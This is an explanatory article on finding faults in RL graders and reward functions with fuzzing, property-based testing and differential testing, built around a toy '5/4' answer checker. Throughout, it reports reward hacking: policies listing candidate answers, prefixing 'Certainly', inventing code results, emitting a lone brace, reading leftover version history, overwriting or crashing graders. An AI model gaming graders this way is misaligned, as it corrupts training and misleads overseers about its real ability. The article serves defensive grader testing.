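# Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing of graders and reward functions

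## What is a grader, and what counts as a mistake by one?

A grader is a program or model that assigns a reward to an AI system's output. Developers use graders to score finished models on benchmarks and to train new ones, where the score is used to update the model's weights. Many researchers call graders "verifiers". Most graders are ordinary software, often short, and they have bugs. Software engineers developed fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing to find inputs that a program handles incorrectly. Developers can use these methods to search for outputs that a grader scores wrongly, ideally before a model produces them during training.

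### From an output to a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards from automatic checks. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open language models. Before then, the usual practice was to train a second network, a reward model, on human preferences between answers and use its score as the reward. The Tulu developers replaced the reward model with a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a fixed reward if the response is correct (they settled on 10) and 0 otherwise. For grade-school word problems, the function extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the answer key.

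In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy. For present purposes a policy is a source of outputs: given a prompt, it produces each possible response with some probability, and training shifts those probabilities. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, set out how a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, does the shifting. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the grader gives each a reward r of 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes for each response

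advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the policy generates eight responses and the grader passes two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then makes responses like the two that passed more probable and responses like the other six less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Correctness affects the advantages only through the grader's scores.

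### What a grader takes as input

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". This definition is broad, and a tester first needs to establish what the grader reads, because its possible inputs are the space to search.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical answer checker as a program that extracts a substring from the response, normalises it, and compares it with a reference answer under some notion of equivalence. A tool-call validator reads a structured string instead. A tool call is a message, normally in the JSON data format, that a model sends to make an outside program do something, such as add a meeting to a calendar. The validator parses the message and checks the tool's name, the required fields and perhaps their values. Very few strings are valid JSON, so random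 strings will almost never get past the parsing step.

A test suite grades a program by running it on a few chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if it is right on those inputs, and published suites do let such programs through. With agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools, the grader often has to check the state they leave behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing that it has booked the flight. The announcement proves little, so the grader should look in the database for a reservation. The grader's input space is then every combination of files, tables and settings that the agent could have produced.

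Reward models and language-model judges both take free text as input. A reward model uses learned weights to map a prompt and response to a number. It has no explicit rule for a tester to read, and someone has to choose a threshold before it can be said to "accept" a response. A language-model judge is a general model instructed to assess the response, perhaps against a reference answer or a list of criteria. It may give different verdicts on the same response in different runs. Unlike an answer checker, it also receives the response in the same input as its instructions.

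### Acceptance and correctness

A grader makes a mistake when its decision about an output disagrees with whether the output is actually correct. Ray (2026) fuzzed RLVR graders in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* and defines A(c) as 1 if the grader accepts an output c and 0 if it doesn't, and T(c) as 1 if c is actually correct and 0 if it isn't.

Take the question "What is 3/4 + 1/2?", whose answer is 5/4, and a checker that accepts any response in which the string "5/4" appears. All four combinations are easy to produce:

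| | T(c) = 1: does the task | T(c) = 0: does not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| A(c) = 1: accepted | "The answer is 5/4." (correct acceptance) | "5/4 is tempting, but the answer is 2." (wrong acceptance) |
| A(c) = 0: refused | "1.25" (wrong rejection) | "The answer is 2." (correct rejection) |

A wrong acceptance is called a false positive, and a wrong rejection is called a false negative. The checker makes more errors of both kinds than the table shows. It accepts "15/4" because it ends in "5/4", the string the checker looks for. It rejects "10/8", which equals 5/4, and "5 / 4", which differs only in its spaces.

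Graders in real use make mistakes similar to the one in this toy example. One of the four checkers that Xin audited accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Anthropic describes the opposite mistake in a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". This was one of several faults. After researchers fixed them and gave the model a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

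Software testing already has names for two desirable properties of a grader. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call a procedure for judging behaviour sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In the notation above, soundness means that A(c) = 1 implies T(c) = 1, and completeness is the converse. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a grader that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues add that a procedure cannot, in general, be both. A report that a change to a grader removed all wrong acceptances therefore means little unless it also gives the amount of correct work the grader now refuses.

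T(c) also depends on how someone defines the task. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a response reaches 5/4 through two errors that cancel, accepting it is correct when the task is to find the number but wrong when the task is to reason validly. In a messier case from Anthropic, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Whether that was a wrong rejection depends on T, so testing the grader cannot settle it.

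### Why the two mistakes have different effects

An exploit is an output, or a way of producing outputs, that earns reward without doing the task. Some wrong acceptances make poor exploits. "5/4 is tempting, but the answer is 2" helps only a policy that already has the correct answer, 5/4. A response that lists every fraction from 1/4 to 20/4 is much more useful, because it passes without any addition and will also pass on the next question about quarters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which something similar happened. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but those trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead, and the grader passed them because it checked only the labels.

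Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a policy toward exploits at the expense of the task. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Krueger and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, describing it as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Two reward functions can meet this condition over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find those that raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. But it means that being nearly right doesn't guarantee that a grader with even a few wrong acceptances is unhackable.

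When a grader accepts some wrong responses, training can raise the average reward while making the model worse at the task. For a grader that never rejects a correct response, Moya and colleagues write the average reward as the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrong response that the grader accepts. If a policy starts with 40% correct responses and 10% accepted errors, its average reward is 0.5. If training moves it to 30% correct responses and 50% accepted errors, the average reward rises to 0.8.

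A wrong rejection withholds reward that an output deserved. If a grader wrongly rejects "1.25", that answer gets no reward, and its advantage is negative whenever another response in the group passes. The policy can recover by writing "5/4" instead, without changing its arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker into which they had planted known kinds of errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as they did without the errors. When it rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then went on to learn the sums.

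Planted wrong acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and stopped improving at a level below that reached with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that only 0.6% of answers were then correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

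The asymmetry has exceptions. If a grader refuses every answer in some domain, the policy learns nothing there, and Gupta and Joshi cite work in which ordinary wrong rejections lowered final accuracy as well as slowing training. Researchers also disagree about how dangerous wrong acceptances are. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts an account in which RLVR is robust to them and any hacking comes from the base model with one in which training amplifies them. Part of the disagreement comes from studying different errors. Many of the reassuring experiments flip rewards at random, and a policy cannot learn to trigger random errors. The 5/4 checker errs on every response with a certain visible feature, which a policy can learn to produce. Knowing which outputs a grader misjudges is therefore more useful to a tester than knowing its overall error rate.

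### The oracle problem

To find such outputs, a tester has to be able to recognise them. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into an input, the program under test, its output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", which is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The oracle needs a source for this rule, and the difficulty of supplying one is called the oracle problem.

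A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is meant to do, so a tester can recognize one without a specification. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. They attribute fuzzing's success at finding crashes to it, because the rule "do not crash" applies to every input.

A wrong acceptance gives no such signal. If the 5/4 checker crashes, it produces an error message. If it accepts "5/4 is tempting, but the answer is 2", it logs a 1, just as it would for a correct response. Ray calls this a silent false positive. The tester can't look up T(c) either, since a team that could compute it easily would have used it as the grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that studies of reward hacking have had to rely on later evaluations, probes, held-out tests or anecdote, because the true reward of an individual response is normally unavailable.

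More logging does not help detect a grader's mistakes if the grader is the only source of knowledge about correctness. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same grader, prompts and training algorithm. Every accepted response is correct in the first situation, but some are wrong in the second. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution, and no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two situations. The proof does not apply when someone has another way to check correctness, such as a person who can add fractions and reads the response. Detecting mistakes requires some such outside knowledge, and methods for testing graders are largely ways to get it with little effort.

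Even crashes can go unnoticed if the surrounding code catches them and records a reward of 0. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer would then appear to reject them all. For this reason, Xin counted failures to return a verdict separately from refusals, and found that one checker returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers it was supposed to handle.

### Three methods and three levels of access

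Coverage-guided fuzzing generates many inputs by altering earlier ones, and keeps those that make the grader run code no previous input had reached. Property-based testing generates inputs of a given kind and checks a property that must hold for all of them, such as that two ways of writing the same number get the same verdict. Differential testing gives the same outputs to two graders and looks at the cases where they disagree.

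Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing differ in how they address the oracle problem, the problem of telling whether an output is correct. Fuzzing supplies inputs but no oracle, except for detecting crashes. Property-based testing uses a stated property as a partial oracle, and differential testing uses a second grader. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) uses the term "partial oracle", in discussing differential testing and a close relative of property-based testing, for an oracle that can judge the program on only some inputs.

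How well a search works depends on what it can observe about the program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) sorts fuzzers into three groups on this basis. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, here c and A(c). A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals and can work out which input would reach a given line. A grey-box fuzzer uses partial information about the internals, such as which parts of the code ran, and is faster than a white-box fuzzer as a result.

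Random input rarely satisfies an exact condition, a standard weakness of black-box fuzzing that *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) also stresses. Even with the 5/4 checker, a string of 100 random printable characters contains "5/4" only about once in 8,750 tries, while anyone with the source code can copy "5/4" from it.

A policy in ordinary RLVR training has black-box access, and Ray notes that it needs only repeated reward feedback. But it guesses far better than a random string generator, because a language model asked for 3/4 + 1/2 will often write "5/4". In agent environments, it may also see more than the reward. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts, and Gupta and Joshi cite training runs in which the policy could overwrite the grader. A tester with less access than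 the policy can miss exploits that are plainly visible to the policy during training.

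## How does coverage-guided fuzzing search a grader's inputs?

Fuzzing began as a way to crash programs with random data. In 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had his students feed random input to standard Unix command-line programs, and 25 to 33 percent of the programs crashed. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which code each input executes. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made the method popular. Many projects now use AFL's successor, AFL++, or a similar tool, libFuzzer.

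### The loop

The tester starts by giving the fuzzer a program and a few example inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer puts the seeds in a queue and then repeats four steps, often thousands of times a second:

1. Choose a seed from the queue.
2. Mutate it, which means making one or more random changes to a copy.
3. Run the program on the mutated copy and record which code it executes.
4. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the queue as a new seed. If the program crashed or hung, save the copy for the tester. Otherwise, discard it.

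AFL's first mutations are small and systematic. It flips bits, adds small numbers, and overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer. Then, in a stage called havoc, it applies between 2 and 128 random edits in a row. If that produces nothing new, it joins pieces of two seeds. The tester can also supply a dictionary of strings to insert, which for a maths checker might include "Final answer:" and other phrases that the checker looks for.

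The compiler adds a few instructions at each branch of the program to record coverage. AFL counts how often execution passes from one block of code to the next, and sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more). It therefore treats an input that runs a loop twenty times as new even if an earlier input ran it once. Suppose an answer checker loops over every fraction in a response before it decides. A response that lists the fractions from 1/4 to 20/4 would run that loop twenty times, and AFL would probably keep it as a seed. AFL would not report the response to the tester, because the checker did not crash.

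### A four-byte example

Fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme explains the value of coverage with a tiny program in a talk for the software engineering research series It Will Never Work in Theory. The program takes four characters and crashes if they are "bad!". It checks them in order and stops at the first mismatch. Each character can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that generates all four at random needs 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, tries on average.

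Now suppose the fuzzer starts from a random string and changes one character at a time. To make progress, it must pick the first position (a 1 in 4 chance) and put a "b" there (1 in 256), which takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average. The new string reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer then mutates only the newest seed, each of the other three characters also takes 1,024 tries on average, for a total of 4 × 1,024 = 4,096.

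A fuzzer that picks seeds at random wastes some of its tries on older seeds. The next step takes 2 × 1,024 tries with two seeds in the queue, 3 × 1,024 with three, and 4 × 1,024 with four.

| Method | Average tries to reach "bad!" |
|---|---|
| Four random characters each time | 4,294,967,296 |
| Coverage feedback, seed chosen at random | 10,240 |
| Coverage feedback, newest seed always chosen | 4,096 |

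Finding a secret string of n characters takes 256ⁿ tries with random generation, but 256n² with coverage feedback if the fuzzer mutates the newest seed. For four characters, that is about 4.3 billion tries versus 4,096. Böhme notes that 4 billion tries take only 6.3 seconds on his machine because the program does almost nothing, but graders are slower. At a millisecond per call, random generation would take about 50 days and coverage feedback about four seconds. A white-box fuzzer would need about three inputs, but it may spend a long time on each.

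Coverage guidance reduces the number of guesses needed to match a string only if the program checks one character at a time. If the program compares the whole string in one operation, there is only one branch, so a guess with three correct characters produces the same coverage as a guess with none. Python graders usually compare strings this way.

### Connecting a fuzzer to a grader

A fuzzer produces bytes, so the tester has to write a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into a response to a particular prompt and passes it to the grader. For the 5/4 checker, the harness decodes the bytes as text, calls the checker on it, and lets any exception propagate instead of recording a reward of 0.

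The harness should call the same outer function that the training code calls, or the search will skip the steps that extract and clean up the answer. It should normally take prompts and reference solutions from real tasks. A policy controls only the response, so a crash caused by an absurd answer key is of little interest. In an agent environment, the harness must also restore the files and databases before each run. Otherwise, a strange verdict may depend on something an earlier input left behind.

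Harness mistakes are common even in mature projects. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which harness design accounted for 61.7% of the obstacles that stop coverage from growing. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The auditors submitted 53 fixes, and maintainers or tests confirmed 45 of them. The audit also exposed a 25-year-old bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that faulty harnesses had hidden.

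Random byte changes suit image files better than JSON tool calls, which rarely parse after a few dozen of them. Ray ran into this problem when replaying 80 wrong tool calls against jsonschema, an open-source validator. It accepted none of them, which looks like a perfect score, but all 80 had failed at the parsing stage. The replay therefore gave no information about how the validator treats a call that is well formed and wrong. (Ray reports this as "zero coverage", meaning the share of inputs that parsed and not the share of code that ran.)

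Structure-aware fuzzing changes an input without breaking its format. For JSON, the fuzzer parses a seed into a tree, removes a field or swaps a value, and writes the tree out again. For other formats, a tester can write a grammar, a set of rules from which the fuzzer builds valid inputs. This matters most when the inputs are programs, since a random edit to a program nearly always causes a syntax error. Fuzzilli, a Google fuzzer for browsers' JavaScript engines, so generates whole JavaScript programs. To fuzz a test suite, a tester could start with a correct solution and change one comparison or return value at a time.

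A fuzzer can also miss faults by following the format too strictly, so a good set of mutations has to include some that deliberately depart from its conventions. Most JSON libraries store an object as a dictionary with one value for each key, so a fuzzer that edits dictionaries cannot produce duplicate keys. Duplicate keys are one of the cases that Ray's weak tool-call grader got wrong.

### Faults that show without knowing the right answer

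A fuzzer can find several kinds of grader fault with an implicit oracle, or with one nearly as simple.

Exceptions are the simplest grader bugs for a fuzzer to find. A checker that converts "5/0" into a fraction will raise a division error unless its code handles a zero denominator. Few people would think to test the superscript "²" by hand, but in Python `isdigit()` accepts it and `int()` then raises an exception.

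A grader can also hang or run out of memory. If it evaluates arithmetic in a response, an expression such as 9^(9^(9^9)) is enough to cause this. Some text-matching patterns take twice as long to run for each character added to the response. Ray's list of typical bugs includes a code grader with no time limit, which can stall if the submitted program contains an infinite loop.

Parser confusion occurs when two parts of a system read the same text differently. Suppose a tool call gives a meeting's date twice, first as May 1 and then as May 2. If the grader uses Python's standard JSON parser, which keeps the last value, and the calendar program keeps the first, the grader approves a meeting on May 2 and the calendar records one on May 1. A harness can detect the duplicate by comparing the keys in the text with those in the parsed object, without knowing which date the user wanted. Ray also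 tested graders that extract a JSON object from the surrounding text. Such a grader could accept a response that quotes the correct call and then declines to make it.

These faults can change what a policy learns. If the training code records a crash as 0, a crash on a correct response acts as a wrong rejection. If the code instead drops the response from the group, a policy can avoid a negative advantage by crashing the grader whenever its answer is likely to be wrong.

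To detect most wrong acceptances, the tester needs another oracle. In Ray's approach, the fuzzer labeled each generated response with a value for T(c), based on the mutation that produced it. If the task is to schedule a meeting on May 2 and the fuzzer changes the date in a correct call to May 3, the new call is wrong by construction. The label is reliable only if the mutation affects correctness as assumed. Changing a date nearly always makes a call wrong, but rewording an email may not.

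### Full coverage and the 5/4 checker

The checker from the previous section fits in four lines of Python:

```
def grade(response):
    if "5/4" in response:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Two inputs, "5/4" and "hello", execute every line and both branches of the grader, so a coverage-guided fuzzer that has run them discards everything it generates afterward. It may well run "15/4" or "5/4 is tempting, but the answer is 2", which the grader wrongly accepts, but it drops them because they follow the same path as "The answer is 5/4". Coverage led the search toward the fault in the four-byte program because that fault had its own branch. It can't do that here, since wrong acceptances share a branch with correct ones.

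The checker's real defect is that it never looks for the answer the response finally settles on, and this missing step has no branch for a fuzzer to cover. In an experiment by Ray, a tool-call grader that checked only for the required keys accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding a check of the tool's name reduced this to 374, and adding a check of the argument values reduced it to 187. Three further checks, for extra fields, duplicate keys and text around the JSON object, reduced it to zero. A fuzzer could have executed every line of the original grader without revealing that these five checks were missing.

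Coverage can also mislead in ordinary software, even when the faulty code is present. In 2024 Google reported a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably existed for two decades, and said that "line coverage is not a guarantee that a function is free of bugs" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, explain that reaching a line often isn't enough to trigger its bug. The program may also have to be in a particular state that only a certain sequence of earlier steps produces.

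Code coverage provides almost no information about a learned grader such as a reward model, because the model runs the same code for nearly every response of a given length. Researchers have tried tracking which neurons become active instead.

### Other signals to guide the search

A fuzzer can use any signal that tells it which inputs are worth keeping, and a grader offers several besides coverage.

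The reward is the most direct guide for the search. Ray ran a search that kept outputs that a weak grader accepted and a stricter one rejected, mutated them, and repeated the process. Such outputs made up 51% of the initial maths cases, 89% of the tool calls and 53% of the programs. After one round, they made up 100% of all three. In another experiment, a search over a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit in the tool-call grader within two queries in 98 of 100 trials. This second result measures how bad the grader was more than how well the reward guided the search, because the grader accepted about 87% of wrong tool calls. If 87% of the pool were exploits, two random draws would find one 98% of the time.

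With a better grader, a reward of 0 or 1 gives a fuzzer no direction until the first success. Böhme and colleagues likewise consider bugs in general too rare to steer a fuzzer, so they regard coverage as an excellent objective despite its limits.

With partial scores, the fuzzer can again detect progress. If a code grader awards a tenth of the reward for each of ten tests, the fuzzer can keep any program that passes a test no earlier program passed. The search can then solve the tests one at a time, as with the separate branches in the four-byte example. A policy can also make progress this way, so a grader that gives partial credit is easier to exploit step by step.

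A fuzzer can record comparison operands, the two values that a program compares. With the 5/4 checker, it would capture the string "5/4" that the checker searches for, and could copy it into the next input. AFL++ and libFuzzer both have versions of this technique, which largely solves the problem of comparing whole strings. Operands also help with numbers. One checker that Xin audited accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000, and a fuzzer that records the difference between the two values can move toward the edge of the tolerance, where a tester would want to look.

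Tracking which combination of sub-checks passes gives a fuzzer finer feedback than tracking branches. Suppose a validator runs five yes-or-no checks on a tool call and then combines the results. One input that passes all five and one that fails all five cover every branch but only two of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A fuzzer that keeps one input for each new combination will eventually produce calls with partly correct contents, such as the right tool name and a wrong date. If the validator accepts such a call, it is a good candidate for the tester to inspect.

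The tester can also work around the missing branch by adding the absent check to the harness as a sub-check, where it does not affect the grader's verdict. For the 5/4 checker, the harness could crash whenever the checker accepts a response whose last number is not 5/4. Both wrong acceptances above would then cause a crash. Fuzzers for C programs rely on a similar device, the sanitizer, which inserts checks into the program so that a silent memory error stops it. A memory sanitizer works on any C program, but someone has to think of the right check for each kind of grader.

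### How well coverage predicts bugs

Coverage-guided fuzzing has a long record of finding bugs in conventional software. According to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Google has since connected the service to CodeMender, which looks for the cause of each bug and prepares a patch. Fuzzing also still finds faults in code that people have fuzzed for years. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities in six months in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep, a bug finder based on a language model, found 45, and the overlap was only 25%. In separate experiments on older bugs, the overlap was nearer 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one of the tools could find.

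Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2%. This suggests that even a short run is worthwhile for a grader nobody has fuzzed before.

The same data link bugs to changes in coverage. Coverage rose in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 20.6% of those that did not. But it also fell more often in the sessions that found a bug (27.9% against 18.4%), and in a fifth of them it didn't change. Developers edit their code between sessions, and an edit can both introduce a bug and change coverage, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reaching new code.

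Controlled comparisons of fuzzers have given mixed results. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) argued that there is no fundamental reason why maximising coverage should find bugs, and recommended coverage only as a secondary measure. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), most rank correlations between line coverage and the number of distinct bugs were below 0.60, where 1 means that the two always rise together.

Böhme and colleagues then ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with twenty 23-hour campaigns for each fuzzer-program pair, and found 235 distinct bugs. The average correlation between coverage and bugs found was 0.91, partly because both totals can only grow during a campaign. The correlation between the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found was only about 0.50, and the fuzzer that covered the most code often did not find the most bugs.

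*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that part of the disagreement was noise. Bugs are scarce, so luck has a large influence on a ranking by bugs found. The study split the test programs into random halves and checked how well rankings by coverage and by bugs found on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other. Coverage predicted it better than bug counts did on FuzzBench, the Google platform that supplied the earlier data, and equally well on Magma, a benchmark designed around known bugs. This is a good reason to use coverage when choosing between fuzzers.

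The correlation that Böhme and colleagues found is a much weaker reason to trust a grader whose code a fuzzer has fully covered. They used sanitizers to detect bugs, so their result concerns memory errors and similar faults in C programs, and wrong acceptances like the 5/4 example would not have counted. Their programs also had thousands of branches that no fuzzer reached in 23 hours, so coverage could separate a thorough search from a shallow one, whereas a fuzzer fully covers a small answer checker almost at once. Coverage is more useful for the large libraries that such a checker calls to parse formulas or simplify algebra, where whole regions of code may run only for notation that no seed contains.

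## What can property-based testing check about a grader?

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Python programmers usually use a similar library called Hypothesis. A property-based test can distinguish a wrong acceptance from a correct one that runs the same code, which a coverage-guided fuzzer cannot do. This works only if someone has written a rule that the wrong acceptance breaks.

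The tester writes a generator, which draws inputs, and a property, which must hold for every input drawn. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the goal as

for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f is the program, X is the set of its possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. X is usually too large to test in full, so the library draws a sample. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. When an input breaks the property, the library shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still fail, until it can't find a simpler one that fails.

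### A test of the 5/4 checker

This Hypothesis test covers responses of the form "The answer is n/d.":

```
from fractions import Fraction
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 999), st.integers(1, 999))
def test_final_answer(n, d):
    correct = Fraction(n, d) == Fraction(5, 4)
    assert grade(f"The answer is {n}/{d}.") == int(correct)
```

The test passes if the checker accepts the response exactly when the fraction equals 5/4. The test can easily compute the right verdict because it has n and d as numbers before it writes them into a sentence, while the checker receives only the sentence. Building a response from a known answer avoids much of the oracle problem.

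Suppose Hypothesis draws 385 and 471. The fraction is about 0.82, but the sentence contains "5/4", so the checker accepts it and the test fails. Shrinking could then go like this:

| Fraction tried | Checker's verdict | Equal to 5/4? | Test | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385/471 | 1 | no | fails | start here |
| 0/471 | 0 | no | passes | discard |
| 5/471 | 1 | no | fails | keep |
| 5/1 | 0 | no | passes | discard |
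| 5/4 | 1 | yes | passes | discard |
| 5/40 | 1 | no | fails | keep |

The smallest numerator in any failing pair is 5, and the smallest denominator that fails with it is 40. Hypothesis tries more candidates than this and may reach 5/40 by different steps. The shrunk example is more useful to the developer than the original because "5/4" is much easier to see at the start of 5/40 than in the middle of 385/471.

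The generator determines which faults the test is likely to find. The grader wrongly accepts about one pair in 90 in this way, so 100 uniform draws would include at least one such pair about two-thirds of the time. It wrongly rejects only one pair in 5,400, such as 10/8, and 100 draws would include at least one of these less than 2% of the time. Hypothesis favours certain values, so its real rates differ somewhat. A tester looking for wrong rejections should draw a single number k and write the fraction as 5k/4k, which makes every response correct. The test then fails at k = 2.

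### Six properties of a good grader

The same approach works for rules that apply to almost any grader. The table checks six of them against the 5/4 checker.

| Property | Example | Holds? | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | "The answer is 5/4." | yes | a wrong rejection, or a faulty reference |
| Equivalent answers get the same verdict | 5/4 and 10/8 | no | a wrong rejection if the answers are right, a wrong acceptance if they are wrong |
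| Changing the final answer of a correct response turns the verdict from 1 to 0 | 5/4 becomes 5/40 | no | a wrong acceptance, if the original passed |
| Irrelevant text does not alter the verdict | "The answer is 2." becomes "Written on 5/4. The answer is 2." | no | a wrong acceptance here, a wrong rejection if the response is correct |
| An empty output earns nothing | a response with no characters | yes | a wrong acceptance |
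| Repeated grading gives the same verdict | one response, graded twice | yes | an error of either kind |

Graders break even some of the properties that look too obvious to test. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, ran the 164 reference solutions of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against a much larger collection of tests. Twenty-one solutions failed, mostly because of bugs on unusual inputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy against a grader that included a language model, and the policy learned to earn reward with a nearly empty output, a single opening brace.

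Four of the six properties compare two runs of the grader. Testers call such a property a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs must be related when the inputs differ in a known way. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which lets a tester check a sine function without knowing the sine of any particular number. For a grader, let t be a rewrite that preserves correctness, so that T(t(c)) = T(c). If A(t(c)) differs from A(c), one of the two verdicts must be wrong. For instance, the 5/4 checker accepts 15/4 and refuses 3.75, so one of those verdicts is wrong whatever the question was. The tester needs the correct answer only to tell which one.

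A metamorphic relation misses errors that affect both runs. A grader that accepts everything gives equivalent answers the same verdict, ignores irrelevant text and gives the same verdict on repeated runs. It also accepts the reference solution, and fails only the tests that change the final answer or submit an empty output. A grader that rejects everything fails only the tests that use the reference solution or change the final answer. Changing the answer is the only check in the table that catches both graders. It has to start from a correct response, because changing 6/4 to 7/4 turns one wrong answer into another.

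These properties extend to agents if the generator edits actions instead of text. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated environments, altered a task's reference actions in ways known to preserve or destroy their correctness, then checked that the grader judged each version correctly.

### Wrong rejections by maths checkers

Xin tested the equivalence property by applying up to 43 kinds of rewrite to each of 4,990 reference answers and collecting 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used library from the AI company Hugging Face. Both accepted a fraction written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

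For the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, which are easy to fix, and not the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But the 93% figure depends heavily on the generator. About half of the rewrites given to this checker changed only whitespace or punctuation. It rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, but it was given 25 times as many whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Failure counts from generated inputs can show that a fault exists, but not how often a policy would run into it.

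That requires grading responses that models actually wrote. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths training sets, treating GPT-4o's judgements as correct. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Nearly everything the checkers accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the checker. A typical mistake was rejecting 45° when the answer key had π/4. On a set of general science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those models solving harder problems with more complicated answers.

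*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to regrade 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had refused. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. This is consistent with a recall of about 0.9, because the 38.5% is a share of refused responses, not of correct ones. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker that refuses a tenth of the correct ones and all 200 wrong ones is mistaken in 80 of its 280 refusals, or 29%.

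Xu and colleagues sorted the wrong rejections into seven classes and 31 subclasses, which a tester could turn into generators. Natural language caused the most wrong rejections, as when the answer key has "any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Differences in formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5).

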